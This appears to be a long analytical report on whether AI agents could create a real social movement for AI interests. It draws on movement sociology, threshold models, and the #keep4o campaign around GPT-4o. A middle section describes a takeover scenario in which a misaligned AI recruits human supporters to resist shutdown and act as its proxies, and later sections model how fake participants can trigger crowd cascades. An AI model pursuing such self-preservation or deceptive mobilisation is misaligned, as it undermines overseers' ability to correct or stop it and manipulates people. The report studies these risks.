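# Could AI agents create and sustain a real social movement for AI interests?

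## What would count as a real movement for AI interests?

AI agents are AI systems that take actions over many steps, such as posting, emailing or paying, with little human direction. Whether they could start a movement for AI interests that real people join and keep going depends a good deal on what counts as a movement. Suppose one controller runs a thousand fake accounts that demand legal rights for AI systems. Online, they might look the same as a thousand people who make that demand because each has spent months talking with a chatbot and has come to care what happens to it. Sociologists would not count the fake accounts as a movement, and they would also hesitate to count the people, at least until those people had found each other.

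### What sociologists mean by a social movement

Charles Tilly (2004), in *Social Movements, 1768-2004*, described the social movement as a way of doing politics that people in Western Europe and North America invented after about 1750. It combines three elements. The first is a campaign, a sustained and organised public effort to make claims on an authority. The authority can be a government or an owner of property, so an AI company would count. The second is a repertoire of familiar methods, such as associations, marches, vigils, petitions and statements to the press. The third is participants' repeated displays of worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment, which Tilly shortened to WUNC. In his examples, clergy and mothers with children show worthiness, matching badges show unity, signatures and full streets show numbers, and people who turn out in bad weather or hold firm against repression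 show commitment.

A one-time petition is not a campaign on this account, however many people sign it. A movement is also distinct from the organisations that support it. Tilly also noticed that people apply the label "movement" to almost any collective action they approve of. The label needs care here because enthusiasts and alarmed critics both have reasons to apply it too early.

*How Tilly's WUNC Works* reports three online experiments in which bystanders' ratings of a movement on the four qualities helped to explain how willing they were to take part. But software can fake some of these qualities, which makes WUNC harder to use as a test of authenticity. A thousand accounts can look like a large, united group. Commitment is harder to fake because it requires sacrifice or risk, such as the risk of arrest, which a fake account cannot face. Wilkins (2026), in *The Number of Regular People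 Being Arrested for Protesting Data Centers*, described ordinary Americans who risked their freedom to oppose data centres in their communities.

Mario Diani (1992), in *The concept of social movement*, compared definitions from four schools of research and found that they agreed more than their disputes suggested. He combined them to define a movement as an informal network of people, groups or organisations who are in a political or cultural conflict and share a collective identity, meaning that both they and others see them as being on the same side. This excludes a single organisation, an isolated burst of protest, and a coalition whose members cooperate for a particular gain and then part. The sense of belonging has to outlast the campaign, and in some movements it persists through long quiet periods and provides the basis for the next round of protest.

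The two accounts are broadly compatible. Tilly's later definition with Sidney Tarrow, given in the Commons Library's *What is a social movement?*, keeps the campaigns and displays and adds the networks and solidarities that sustain them.

None of these definitions requires a movement to serve its own members. Diani quotes an earlier formulation by Tilly, in which activists claim to speak for "a constituency lacking formal representation". Jubilee 2000, one of the examples in Tilly's book, campaigned to cancel Third World debt and within four years had national campaigns in 68 countries, including Sweden and Japan. People who campaigned on behalf of AI systems could therefore form an ordinary social movement, whether or not those systems have interests.

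### A test with four conditions

From this material one can build a test. A movement for AI interests is real if:

1. It has sincere supporters, meaning real people who back the cause out of conviction, not for pay and not as fake accounts.
2. Those supporters have ties to one another, and do not connect only through whoever started the effort.
3. They act in public, pressing claims on someone who could grant them, such as a developer, a court or a legislature.
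4. The effort survives after its initiator withdraws.

Scholars have already used the sociological definition of a social movement as a checklist for cases outside its usual scope. In *Decoupling social movements from modernity*, Ebbinghaus (2024) applied Tilly's criteria to the German Peasants' Revolt of 1524 and 1525 and argued that the revolt meets them, although it took place more than two centuries before Tilly's starting date for social movements.

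The first three conditions come more or less directly from Tilly and Diani. The last is stricter than anything they require. Human founders normally belong to the network they build, so a movement that depends on its founder simply has a strong leader. But an AI system could be writing the posts, answering newcomers and managing the schedule, so much of the visible activity might come from a single source. Removing the AI system shows what the people were contributing.

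We can test whether a movement survives its initiator's withdrawal only after the initiator has gone, and many genuine young movements would collapse if they lost their organisers in the first month. Survival is therefore strong evidence that a movement is real, while an early collapse is fairly weak evidence that it was not. Withdrawal also has to mean that the initiator stops directing the movement, because the disappearance of an AI system may itself be the grievance. For example, users protested under the slogan #Keep4o when OpenAI removed a chatbot model they were attached to.

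A supporter can sincerely believe in a group's cause even if a recruiter lied to them about who founded it. One could object that a conviction isn't a person's own if it rests on a lie about how many others share it. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) raise this worry in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*. They describe a synthetic consensus, a false impression of wide agreement that one controller creates through many accounts, and argue that people adjust their opinions to what their peers seem to think. The objection has force, but the survival condition partly addresses it, since a belief that depended only on fake peers should fade once they go silent.

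### Four ways that support could arise

Here, an AI orchestrator is an AI agent or group of agents that plans and directs a campaign, on its own initiative or on a person's instructions. Support for AI interests could develop with or without an orchestrator.

| Case | Who organises | Who the supporters are | Could AI agents take credit for a movement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprompted | People | People | No |
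| Prompted | People, after conversations with AI systems | People | In part |
| Orchestrated | An AI orchestrator | People who sincerely join | Yes |
| Synthetic | An AI orchestrator | Fake accounts | No, there is no movement |

People already advocate for AI interests unprompted, in small AI-rights groups and in print. An essay in Salon (2025) called for grassroots campaigns to win legal recognition of "digital sentience" and imagined a digital Underground Railroad that would help AI systems out of company control. People are entitled to argue for this, and their success or failure would be some evidence of how appealing the cause is, but not of whether an AI agent can organise anyone.

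In *Seemingly conscious AI is coming*, Mustafa Suleyman (2025), who heads Microsoft's AI division, worries about the prompted case. He fears that people will believe so strongly that AI systems are conscious that they will campaign for AI rights and even citizenship. No AI system would have to plan this, since a chatbot could prompt a movement roughly as a novel might. Such a movement could meet all four conditions, but it would only partly answer whether AI agents could create and sustain one. It would show that conversation with AI systems can produce the conviction a movement needs, while people would still do the founding, recruiting and coordinating.

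Only the orchestrated case fully counts as AI agents creating and sustaining a real social movement. In that case, the AI system does the founder's work, and people join because they have come to believe in the cause.

A campaign with only fake supporters is astroturfing, which is an organised campaign disguised as spontaneous support from ordinary people. The term overlaps with two others. An influence operation is an effort to shape opinion or politics while hiding who is behind it. Coordinated inauthentic behaviour, a phrase from the social media platforms, means accounts that work together while misleading others about who runs them. Schroeder and colleagues think a single operator could run thousands of AI personas with lasting identities and memories. Such a crowd might sway a legislator who counts messages, but it has no sincere supporters, and nothing would remain if its controller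 stopped. If it attracts real people who believe its message and start to deal with one another, the synthetic case has become the orchestrated one, and an outsider may not notice the change. Schroeder and colleagues concede that malicious coordination is hard to tell from genuine grassroots activity, which also often comes in bursts. Critics can also mistake real people for bots and dismiss them.

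A less clear case in between is when real people post text that an AI system has written to a central instruction. Kunst, Bierwiaczonek and colleagues (2026) call this "cyborg propaganda" in *Puppets or partners?*. They classify online influence by whether the identities are real and whether participants write their own words. Botnets use fake identities and automated text, troll farms use human staff to operate fake personas, and grassroots action involves real people using their own words. Kunst and colleagues consider whether cyborg propaganda is ordinary citizens pooling their influence or citizens reduced to proxies for someone's hidden directive.

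The four conditions give a usable answer. Participants may sincerely agree with every word of the text an app sends them. But if they deal only with the app, they have no ties to each other, and if they fall silent when the instructions stop, they were never a movement, even if their names are verified.

### Whose interests, and whose idea

AI interests here means outcomes said to be good for AI systems themselves: continued operation, better treatment, rights and autonomy. The definition covers what a campaign demands and leaves open whether AI systems have any welfare to protect. A campaign to keep a model running would have the same practical consequences whether or not the model felt anything. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), it is a common misconception that a misaligned AI, one whose aims conflict with what people intend, would have to be conscious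 to pose a threat. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise defines abilities such as deception and persuasion by a system's observable outputs and their effects.

The interests of AI companies differ from those of AI systems and often conflict with them. A developer may want to retire an old model to save money, while campaigners for that model's continued operation want the developer to keep paying for it. A company that sells the labour of AI systems would lose its product if those systems owned themselves. Sometimes the interests coincide, and a campaign against legal limits on computing power could suit both a developer and an AI system that wanted to grow. As a rough test, if a demand would require the developer to give something up, it is probably a demand for AI interests in the sense meant here. An industry lobby that asks for quicker planning permission for data centres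 does not count, and neither does a user who wants a favourite chatbot back purely for the user's own comfort, although real campaigns will mix these motives.

It also matters whose idea the campaign was. An agent acts for a person when someone has given it the goal, even if that person leaves every later decision to the software. It acts on its own initiative when it starts campaigning unasked, perhaps during an unrelated task. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly distinguishes AI systems that someone directs to undermine human control from systems that do so because they are misaligned. One motive it lists for directing them is ethical, since people who have grown attached to AI systems may want to free them from restrictions. It adds that nobody knows how common such motives are.

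Pure cases may be rare. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which looks at Mali and Ethiopia, concludes that the most plausible near-term threat may be a hybrid in which AI supplies scale and people supply cultural knowledge, credibility and judgement. Whether a person or an agent started a campaign matters a lot to anyone who has to respond to it, though hardly at all to a potential recruit, who could see the same messages either way. The authorities can question or prosecute a person who gave the instructions, but an agent that began campaigning unasked points to a fault in the AI system that other copies may share.

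### Why this is studied as a catastrophic risk

*A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* points out that classic arguments about AI takeover rely heavily on the assumption that the AI could take over very easily and by many routes. Without that assumption, an AI with its own aims faces much harder trade-offs, and human help becomes worth having. *The Memetic Cocoon Threat Model* takes this idea furthest, describing an AI that can plan over long periods and influence beliefs at scale, but cannot seize physical infrastructure without an unacceptable risk of detection and shutdown. The essay argues that such an AI "would build a movement" first and pursue its other aims later.

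Human supporters can vote, which AI systems cannot. They can also do work that has to be done in person, hold money and sign documents. *Consider granting AIs freedom* lists owning property, entering contracts and bringing legal claims among the freedoms that AIs might try to win by persuasion. Until AIs win them, a human ally can do all three on their behalf. A supporter with a passport can also rent computers for them, which matters because the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found in early 2026 that models could not reliably pass cloud providers' identity checks.

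Legal protection may be the largest gain for a movement. Landymore's *Drive to Survive* quotes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who objects to AI rights because they would mean "we're not allowed to shut them down". A movement could partly protect AI systems from shutdown without winning them any rights. Once many citizens care about a system, switching it off means acting against their wishes, and they have freedom of speech and assembly even if the system does not.

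This is not an argument against people who advocate AI welfare openly. *On Bengio and Elmoznino's "Illusions of AI consciousness"* replies that refusing such rights carries risks too: a misaligned system might cooperate less with people, and if some future systems are conscious, the refusal could be severe mistreatment. The catastrophic scenario specifically requires supporters who shield a system whose aims they cannot check.

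The memetic cocoon essay professes to be "very uncertain" and concedes that its takeover scenario also depends on a long period in which AI can persuade crowds but cannot yet take over by force. The scenario further requires one AI, or very few, to be far ahead of the rest, since among many capable systems some would probably try a quicker route. The essay rates this second condition at 2 out of 10. These concessions weaken the takeover story more than the idea of an orchestrated movement, which could form around a much more modest demand. For this report's question, the shakier premise is that people would join at all. The essay supports it by citing the political "-isms" of the past few centuries, all of which had human founders.

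## What makes people join a movement and stay in it?

Most people who sympathise with a cause never do anything for it. In surveys in 16 European countries between 2002 and 2010, 6 to 7% of people said they had joined a lawful demonstration in the previous year, and about a quarter had signed a petition (Klandermans 2015, *Collective Action*). A person or AI agent campaigning for AI interests would face the same reluctance. Researchers have tried to explain it for about sixty years, and their explanations lead to different guesses about how an AI orchestrator would fare.

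### Four explanations of who joins

The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that staying at home is often the rational choice. Movements usually seek collective goods, such as clean air or a law against discrimination, which everyone enjoys once they exist. One extra marcher hardly ever decides the outcome, so a person who wants the law can let others march and benefit anyway, which economists call free riding. Olson thought people would contribute only for selective incentives, meaning benefits that go only to contributors. The textbook chapter *Micromobilization* describes how Cesar Chavez's farm workers' movement, for example, offered a credit union and a consumer cooperative.

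Olson's argument seems to apply even more strongly to a movement for AI interests. If a court granted AI systems a right to continued operation, the people who had marched for it would gain little, except for those who could keep using a chatbot they liked. On Olson's account, hardly anyone would march unless someone paid them, and people who march for pay are not sincere supporters.

Klandermans objects that Olson explains why people stay away from a movement much better than why they join one. Selective incentives cost money, and if citizens have to provide that money, each of them has the same reason to leave it to the others. An AI orchestrator with its own funds could avoid this problem, but only by paying people to attend. Olson also assumed that people decide alone, without consulting friends or worrying about disappointing them.

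People who support a movement may stay out because nobody has contacted them, even in a case that seems to favour Olson. After the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, residents formed an organisation to keep the plant shut and monitor the clean-up. Of the residents who agreed with those goals, only 13% took part. *Micromobilization* lists the reasons that the other 87% gave researchers. Only 5% gave the free rider's reason, that others could do the job. Another 26% had not known that the organisation existed, and 8% said that nobody had invited them, so about a third of the absences seem to reflect a failure of contact. Free riding may have been more common than the 5% suggests, because few people like to admit to it and some of the 18% who mentioned family and personal preoccupations may have been doing it.

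People also join because it feels right or because they enjoy the company. The sociologists John McCarthy and Mayer Zald called supporters who expect no material gain "conscience constituents," and nearly every human supporter of AI interests would be one.

McCarthy and Zald's resource mobilisation theory (1977) holds that grievances alone can't explain protest, because grievances are common and protest is rare. Groups mobilise when they have resources, such as money, organisation and people with time to spare. This is the explanation most favourable to AI agents, which can write, schedule and answer newcomers at any hour. But many of the resources that mattered in past movements were institutions that people already belonged to. Early civil rights organisations in the United States struggled to mount large protests because they lacked a mass base. The Montgomery bus boycott of 1955 succeeded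 because local clergy led it and mobilised people through their churches, where finance committees collected money for the movement and church meetings turned into mass meetings. An AI orchestrator would have no existing membership of this kind, but it could try to win over organisations that do. Klandermans considers that easier than building a new network, but warns that the host organisation may use the campaign for its own ends.

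According to political opportunity theory, which Doug McAdam developed in his work on the civil rights movement, people mobilise when the political system seems open to their claim. In *The social psychology of protest*, van Stekelenburg and Klandermans (2013) connect this to efficacy, the belief that protest can change something, which is strongly correlated with taking part. *Micromobilization* gives the example that a campaign for more student loan money would attract people more easily than one for free higher education. By the same reasoning, a demand that a company keep an old model running should draw supporters sooner than a demand for legal personhood, because the company could agree to it quickly.

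The last explanation is framing, a term that David Snow and Robert Benford brought into movement research for how activists define what is wrong, who is to blame and what people should do. Activists rarely invent these definitions. Klandermans describes a Dutch dispute over disability payments in which supporters of cuts appealed to self-reliance and defenders of the system appealed to mutual responsibility, both ideas far older than the dispute. The frame in the Salon essay about an imagined digital Underground Railroad for AI systems also comes from history. Language models can produce any number of such frames and fit them to the listener. An AI orchestrator would therefore be well placed to build a movement if framing were the hard part.

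Persuading people that a cause is right probably isn't enough to make them join a movement. Klandermans calls this persuasion consensus mobilisation and separates it from action mobilisation, which means getting people to do something about the cause. Movements lose more potential participants in the second step than in the first.

### From agreeing to turning up

Klandermans and Dirk Oegema measured those losses in a study of a 1983 demonstration against the deployment of American cruise missiles in the Netherlands. They divided the path to participation into four steps. A person has to sympathise with the cause, be within reach of the organisers' appeals, want to go, and overcome any obstacles on the day. In their sample, 74% opposed the missiles and 4% took part.

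In a town of 100,000 people, those rates would give 74,000 opponents of the missiles and 4,000 marchers. Only about 5.4% of sympathisers, or roughly one in 18, therefore made it through the three steps after sympathy. Because the shares kept at each step multiply, moderate losses are enough to produce this. If each step had kept 38%, the 74,000 sympathisers would have fallen to about 28,000 within reach, 10,600 who wanted to go, and 4,000 who went. The real losses won't have been so even, but an organiser still gains little from improving one step alone. With these illustrative shares, reaching every sympathiser would raise turnout to about 10,600 and leave more than 63,000 at home.

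A campaign for AI interests would presumably start with fewer sympathisers than the Dutch campaign against missiles. If one person in ten supported it and the same proportion of supporters was lost before the march, about 540 people in the town would march. That estimate may be too high, because the missiles threatened the marchers' own lives.

Walgrave and Klandermans (2010) point out that in the Dutch study, nobody took part unless the organisers had reached them. AI agents could help most with this step, as they can contact very large numbers of people at little cost. Motivating people to attend is harder to automate. According to *Micromobilization*, sympathisers who went thought they could push their government to work against the arms race, though they did not expect to stop the missiles. They also knew other people who intended to go. Friends, relatives and neighbours influenced who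 planned to attend more than contact from a peace organisation did. Illness and work then kept some willing people away.

Sympathisers drop out even when the action takes almost no effort. Oegema and Klandermans later followed people who had said they would sign a petition against the missiles. Several months on, 18.2% had changed their minds, and 14.8% of the rest never signed, so only about 70% of those who had intended to sign did so. Those who changed their minds were weakly committed and had little support around them, while those who still intended to sign but didn't had little contact with people who signed.

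### Who goes through with it, and who comes back

Doug McAdam's study of the 1964 Freedom Summer project helps separate the influence of activist friends from that of prior commitment. The project took volunteers, most of them northern students, to Mississippi to register Black voters at considerable personal risk. McAdam compared the applications of 720 people who went with those of 241 who withdrew. All of them had cared enough to apply, so sympathy with the cause could hardly explain why a quarter stayed behind. Those who went belonged to more organisations, had done more civil rights work, and had stronger and more numerous ties to other participants. Practical freedom helped too. *Micromobilization* reports that only 2% of the volunteers were parents and 22% had full-time jobs, most of them as teachers with the summer off.

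In 1980, David Snow and two colleagues had similarly argued that people join mainly through a tie to someone already in the movement, provided that their other ties don't hold them back. *Micromobilization* describes interviews with 34 women activists, of whom only 8 had become involved on their own initiative. Many attributed their involvement to a change in their beliefs, but for most of them that change came after they were introduced to people in the movement. An AI system that someone talks to every day might serve as a tie to a movement, but these studies can't settle that because nobody in them had such a system.

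McAdam's comparison doesn't rule out the objection, because the keenest applicants may also have made the most activist friends. Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues (2021), in *Persistent Political Engagement*, addressed this problem with a randomised experiment at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, with complete data on 849 students. In 2017 they offered about 45% of the students HK$350 to help estimate the size of the crowd at the 1 July march, an annual protest for political rights. Students had to attend the march to earn the money. Another 20% received a similar offer to help estimate crowding in metro stations, so that the researchers could check whether the payment itself had an effect. They also varied the share of students in the same subject and year who received the march offer (almost none, half or three quarters).

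In 2017 the offer raised turnout by about 10 percentage points, from a little over 1% among students who did not get it, regardless of how many classmates also got it. No money was offered in 2018, but students who had received the 2017 offer were still about 5 points more likely to march. The 2018 effect was larger when more of the class had received the offer, at about 8 points where three quarters had and about 3 where half had. Where almost no classmates had, students who had received the offer were slightly less likely to march than those who had not, though that difference may be due to chance.

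Friendship seems to account for much of this. Students in the classes with many offers reported more new or stronger friendships with politically active people, and they were also the most likely to carry out a plan to march. Bursztyn and colleagues found no compelling evidence that changes in political beliefs or preferences were responsible, but their estimates were too noisy to rule this out.

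This is somewhat encouraging for an AI orchestrator, because people apparently don't have to be sincere the first time they attend to be sincere later. But the students who went without classmates did not come back, and those who did come back had gone with classmates they would keep seeing in lectures. The marches were also legal and peaceful, and their cause had a long local history. A new and odd-sounding cause might retain fewer people.

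It is unclear whether online groups can supply the same companionship. Noam Yuchtman, one of the experimenters, suggested to the American Economic Association that social media might help keep groups together, though he said the question was beyond the paper's scope. The best-documented case is discouraging. In *The Structure of Online Activism*, Lewis, Gray and Meierhenrich (2014) obtained the complete donation and recruitment records of the Save Darfur "Cause" on Facebook, a page whose members could invite others and give money to oppose mass killing in Sudan. Over 989 days it gathered 1,174,612 members but only $90,776.

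Donations averaged less than eight cents a member. The analysis covered only people who had joined at least 300 days before the records ended, so that everyone had time to act. Of these, 72.19% never recruited anyone and 99.76% never donated. Appeals by post usually get donations from 2 to 8% of recipients, and the wider Save Darfur campaign raised more than $1 million that way in the 2008 financial year.

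The most influential 1% of members, together with everyone they brought in directly or indirectly, accounted for about 63% of the membership and 47% of the money. The most active recruiter brought in 1,196 people. AI agents could probably recruit more, but their recruits might be less committed. Lewis and colleagues found that the more people a member recruited, the less likely each recruit was to donate. Recruits were much more likely to donate when the person who invited them had donated, and members who had joined unprompted were more active than those who had been invited.

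Invitations brought in four fifths of the members, but many of the most committed people had found the cause by themselves. Social ties may therefore explain a movement's size better than they explain who becomes most committed. The study covers one cause on one platform, and members may have helped in ways that Facebook did not record. Even so, it suggests that a large membership count should not be treated as evidence of a movement, even when every member is real.

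### One fake participant in a crowd of a hundred

Numbers can still matter, because people watch one another before they act. The sociologist Mark Granovetter built a simple model of this in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). Each person has a threshold, the number of others they must see taking part before they join. Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square where a riot might start. One person has a threshold of 0, one has a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. The person with threshold 1 sees one rioter and joins, which brings in the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 riot.

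If one person's threshold changes from 1 to 2, the instigator still breaks the window, but nobody will join after seeing only one rioter, so the riot ends with one. Although the two crowds are almost identical, a newspaper would describe the first as a mob of radicals and the second as a lone troublemaker among solid citizens.

In general, if r(t) is the share of people who have joined by time t, and F(x) is the share whose thresholds are no higher than x, then r(t + 1) = F(r(t)). The process stops where F(r) = r. In the altered crowd, it stops as soon as 1% of people have joined, because only 1% have thresholds of 1 or less.

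Granovetter's model extends easily to fake participants, though he did not consider them. If one joins the altered crowd and everyone takes it for a real person, onlookers see two people taking part instead of one. Both people with threshold 2 then join, making four visible participants, which is enough for the people with thresholds 3 and 4. The fake participant thus sets off a cascade that continues until all 100 real people are taking part.

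The effect of exposing the fake depends on the timing. Suppose that people can also leave, which Granovetter's simplest version doesn't allow, and that they stay only while the number of other real participants meets their threshold. If someone exposes the fake before anyone has reacted, only the instigator remains. If the exposure comes after both people with threshold 2 have joined, they each still see two other real participants, the instigator and each other. They stay, the person with threshold 3 sees three real participants, and the cascade continues without the fake.

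That result assumes that exposure removes the fake and changes nothing else, but people who learn that someone has deceived them may become more cautious. Suppose the scandal leads everyone except the instigator to want one more companion than before. Even if all 100 have already joined, the most hesitant person now wants 100 others, sees only 99 and leaves. The next most hesitant then leaves for the same reason, and this continues until only the instigator remains.

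| Crowd of 100 | Real people taking part at the end |
|---|---|
| Thresholds 0 to 99 | 100 |
| Threshold 1 changed to 2 | 1 |
| Same altered crowd, with one believed fake | 100 |
| Fake exposed before anyone reacts | 1 |
| Fake exposed after both people with threshold 2 have joined | 100 |
| Fake exposed at any stage, and everyone but the instigator wants one more companion | 1 |

This crowd is fragile because it has no slack. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) describes a crowd in which everyone has a threshold of 1: they all want to act, but each waits for one other person to go first. A single fake participant whom they believed to be real would bring out the entire crowd. Exposing the fake afterwards would hardly matter, since each person could see 99 real companions. So deception would have the most lasting results where many people were already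 willing to act and lacked only someone to go first. Nobody knows what the thresholds are for joining a movement for AI interests.

Large crowds may not need a fake participant. Macy and Evtushenko let simulated people occasionally act against their thresholds, joining a little too early or dropping out by mistake. With thresholds clustered around 25 in groups of 100, only a quarter of the cascades succeeded when everyone followed their thresholds exactly. With a little randomness they all succeeded, because someone eventually joined by accident when the cascade would otherwise have stalled. Groups of 1,000 succeeded even faster. The simulations suggest that a high level of interest can make up for missing instigators in a big population.

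Bigger crowds don't always attract people, although all of this assumes they do. In an earlier experiment by members of the Hong Kong team, students who came to expect a larger protest were less inclined to go, treating the turnout of strangers as a substitute for their own. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that friends have the opposite effect, because they make attendance more enjoyable and easier to arrange. A campaign that faked a crowd of strangers could therefore persuade some sympathisers that they weren't needed.

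Whether people join also depends on whose participation they can see. In Granovetter's crowd, everyone can see everyone else, but in a scattered population people mostly see what their own contacts do. The network scientist Damon Centola found that costly or unfamiliar behaviour spreads as a complex contagion, which means that people usually need reinforcement from several contacts before they adopt it. A single acquaintance can pass on news, but probably can't persuade someone to march for a chatbot's rights if that person's other friends find the idea ridiculous. One controller could try to create a small synthetic consensus by playing several of a person's contacts at once, but this would work only as long as the person believed they were separate people.

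### Where an AI orchestrator would struggle

AI agents could plausibly find sympathisers, write appeals to them and keep in touch with all of them, but the evidence on movements indicates that the main difficulties lie elsewhere.

Trust affects almost every decision about whether to get more involved in a movement. A sympathiser has to believe that the other participants exist, that the person asking is sincere, and that the action might achieve something. In the threshold example, one fake participant could start a cascade only because the crowd believed it was real, and slightly more caution was enough to prevent the cascade. An AI orchestrator would have to earn trust openly as an AI or risk losing its supporters when they discovered what it was.

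Getting people to turn up in person is a separate obstacle, since they can trust a campaign and still stay home. Most of the students who returned to march in Hong Kong had gone the first time alongside classmates, and the Freedom Summer volunteers had strong ties to others who were going. An AI agent can invite people to a march but can't go with them, so it would depend on people to accompany one another.

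Once a movement has attracted some people, it needs leaders who keep working when others drift away and who can hold the rest to their promises. The Save Darfur group had real members and an urgent cause, but it still lost momentum, and most of what it achieved depended on a very small core. If an AI system did all the work of that core, the movement would probably not survive if the system withdrew.

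## Have people already rallied around AI systems?

People have rallied around an AI system at least once, and at first they won. In August 2025, OpenAI removed its GPT-4o model from ChatGPT, then brought it back within days because so many users objected. Some of them were still campaigning in October 2026, eight months after OpenAI removed it again. Other users spent 2025 posting manifestos for characters they believed had awakened inside their chatbots, and a few small organisations now campaign for AI rights. Most of these people seem to have been sincere, but it is harder to establish what the AI systems contributed.

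### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and many users came to like its warm, informal tone. On 6 and 7 August 2025, the company made a new model, GPT-5, the default and took GPT-4o away from most users. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) reports that thousands of people posted petitions, testimonials and protests within hours. One student told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend".

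The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reports that OpenAI brought GPT-4o back within days, but only for paying subscribers. OpenAI (2026) later explained that some of those subscribers had wanted more time to move their work to another model and had preferred GPT-4o's warmth. *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位), describes the model's return as the campaign's only victory.

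In late September 2025, users noticed that ChatGPT was answering emotional or sensitive messages with a different model, even when they had selected GPT-4o. They started another petition. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said publicly that the switching was a safety measure, and it continued.

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February because, it said, only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. The #keep4o movement disputed this figure in its *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026). It argued that OpenAI had calculated the percentage from roughly 800 million users, most of whom had free accounts and could not select GPT-4o. If the movement was right about that total, 0.1% was still about 800,000 people a day.

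Far fewer people than that joined the campaign. Its main petition dates from April 2025, before the first removal. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that it had over 13,000 signatures on 2 February 2026. The petition passed 20,000 during the protests against the retirement but had reached only 23,930 by 11 October.

The organisers threatened a mass cancellation of subscriptions unless OpenAI restored the model, apologised, and released its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), which would let other people run it. OpenAI still retired GPT-4o on 13 February. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, business and education customers could use it inside custom chatbots until 3 April.

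On 28 February, thirty-odd people held a vigil outside OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco, with placards and several hundred paper cranes. Roughly one person attended for every 700 signatures, whereas one sympathiser in 18 marched in the Dutch missile study. The comparison is unfair to the vigil, because people could sign from anywhere in the world and many would have needed a flight to attend.

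A small campaign remains. In late July, a coalition led by an Austrian digital-rights organisation asked OpenAI to release the March 2025 version of GPT-4o under an open licence, or at least to promise not to delete it. On 7 October, a long-time supporter proposed that OpenAI adopt a policy of archiving retired models and publishing their weights. 量子位 observed that supporters had asked for less and less over the year, and that OpenAI had not replied. Developers can still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's API, the paid connection for other companies' software, but Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) reports that access will end on 14 January 2027.

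### What the first protesters said

Huiqian Lai, a researcher at Syracuse University, collected public English-language posts with the #keep4o hashtag, posted on X between 6 and 14 August 2025. After removing duplicates, Lai had 1,482 posts from 381 accounts, an average of almost four per account. Two researchers read and coded every post.

About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, about 13% expressed dependence on it for work and similar tasks, and about 6% expressed both. One user wrote that losing the model without notice was a huge blow to their creative business. Another said goodbye to "Hugh", their name for the chatbot. Well over half the posts fitted none of the study's ten categories, so these views came from a minority of an already unusually vocal group.

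Lai also looked for what turned private complaints into a collective protest. Posts that mentioned a loss of choice were nearly twice as likely as other posts to claim rights (27.7% against 14.9%), but not clearly more likely to express grief or betrayal. Most of the difference came from 31 posts with coercive words such as "forced" or "imposed", 16 of which (51.6%) claimed rights. Of the 41 posts that described the lost choice in milder terms, 14.6% claimed rights, about the same share as in the other posts.

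Sixteen posts are not much evidence for a theory, and Lai calls the pattern suggestive. But it makes sense, because the removal gave GPT-4o users the same grievance on the same day. They also had a clearer target than most movements start with, since one company had made the decision and could reverse it at once.

The campaign's press release greatly overstated these results. It called the protest "mathematically predictable" and said that users whose agency had been violated were twice as likely to join the resistance. The study can't show who was more likely to join, because Lai only measured which words appeared together and everyone in the study was already posting under the hashtag.

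### The users' interests or the model's?

The rights in Lai's study were users' rights to choose a model, consent to changes and have a say in how the company runs its service. One protester wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to." Users of a discontinued word processor could make the same complaint, though they would probably feel less strongly about it.

The users' interests can differ from the model's. If OpenAI deleted GPT-4o and replaced it with a perfect imitation, most users would have what they wanted, but the original model would be gone. If OpenAI instead kept the weights on a disk and never ran them again, the model would survive in some sense, but its users would get nothing.

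Most of the #Keep4o demands concern the first kind of interest. In the press release, campaigners ask for renewed access and an apology to users, and describe GPT-4o as a "cognitive prosthetic" that disabled people rely on. Open weights, another demand, would also let people keep using the model.

Some supporters clearly cared about the model itself. On OpenAI's developer forum, *Feedback on Deprecation of ChatGPT-4o Feb 17, 2026 API Endpoint* contains a plea to preserve one version of GPT-4o as "a living identity", on the grounds that a similar model is not the same entity. The petition *Save GPT-4o*, from February 2026, is signed on behalf of users, developers, researchers and "companions". A perfect imitation would not comfort people who think this way. In July, the coalition asked OpenAI, as a fallback, to at least not delete the model, which would serve these people too. But the request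 came after a year of defeats, so campaigners may have made it only because they had lowered their hopes.

*Save GPT-4o* cites a precedent from Anthropic, a rival developer, which promised in November 2025 to keep the weights of every model it had publicly released for at least as long as the company existed, and to interview models before retiring them. When Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026, it kept the model available to paying users and gave it a blog. *The AI Welfare Movement's Uncertainty Principle* describes the model's fan base, but those fans didn't have to protest to get these measures. A developer can evidently meet some AI interests, as campaigners define them, without a movement forcing it to.

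Some petitions since then have defended users' interests, and others AI interests. *Keep ChatGPT Standard Voice Mode & All 9 Voices Permanent*, from November 2026, argues entirely from users' choice and accessibility. *End Torture, Humiliation, and Coercive Abuse in AI Interactions* asks governments and companies for standards on deliberately inducing distress in AI systems, after someone published a project described as an "AI torture chamber". This second petition is clearly a campaign for AI interests, and its signers have nothing obvious to gain from it.

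### Spiral personas

A stranger episode had begun in the spring of 2025. The AI researcher Adele Lopez searched Reddit for people who had become absorbed in conversations with chatbots, and described what she found in *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025). Many were speaking for a persona, a character the chatbot had adopted. These personas shared odd interests, including spirals, recursion and their own awareness, so she called them spiral personas. Nearly all the cases seemed to have started with GPT-4o.

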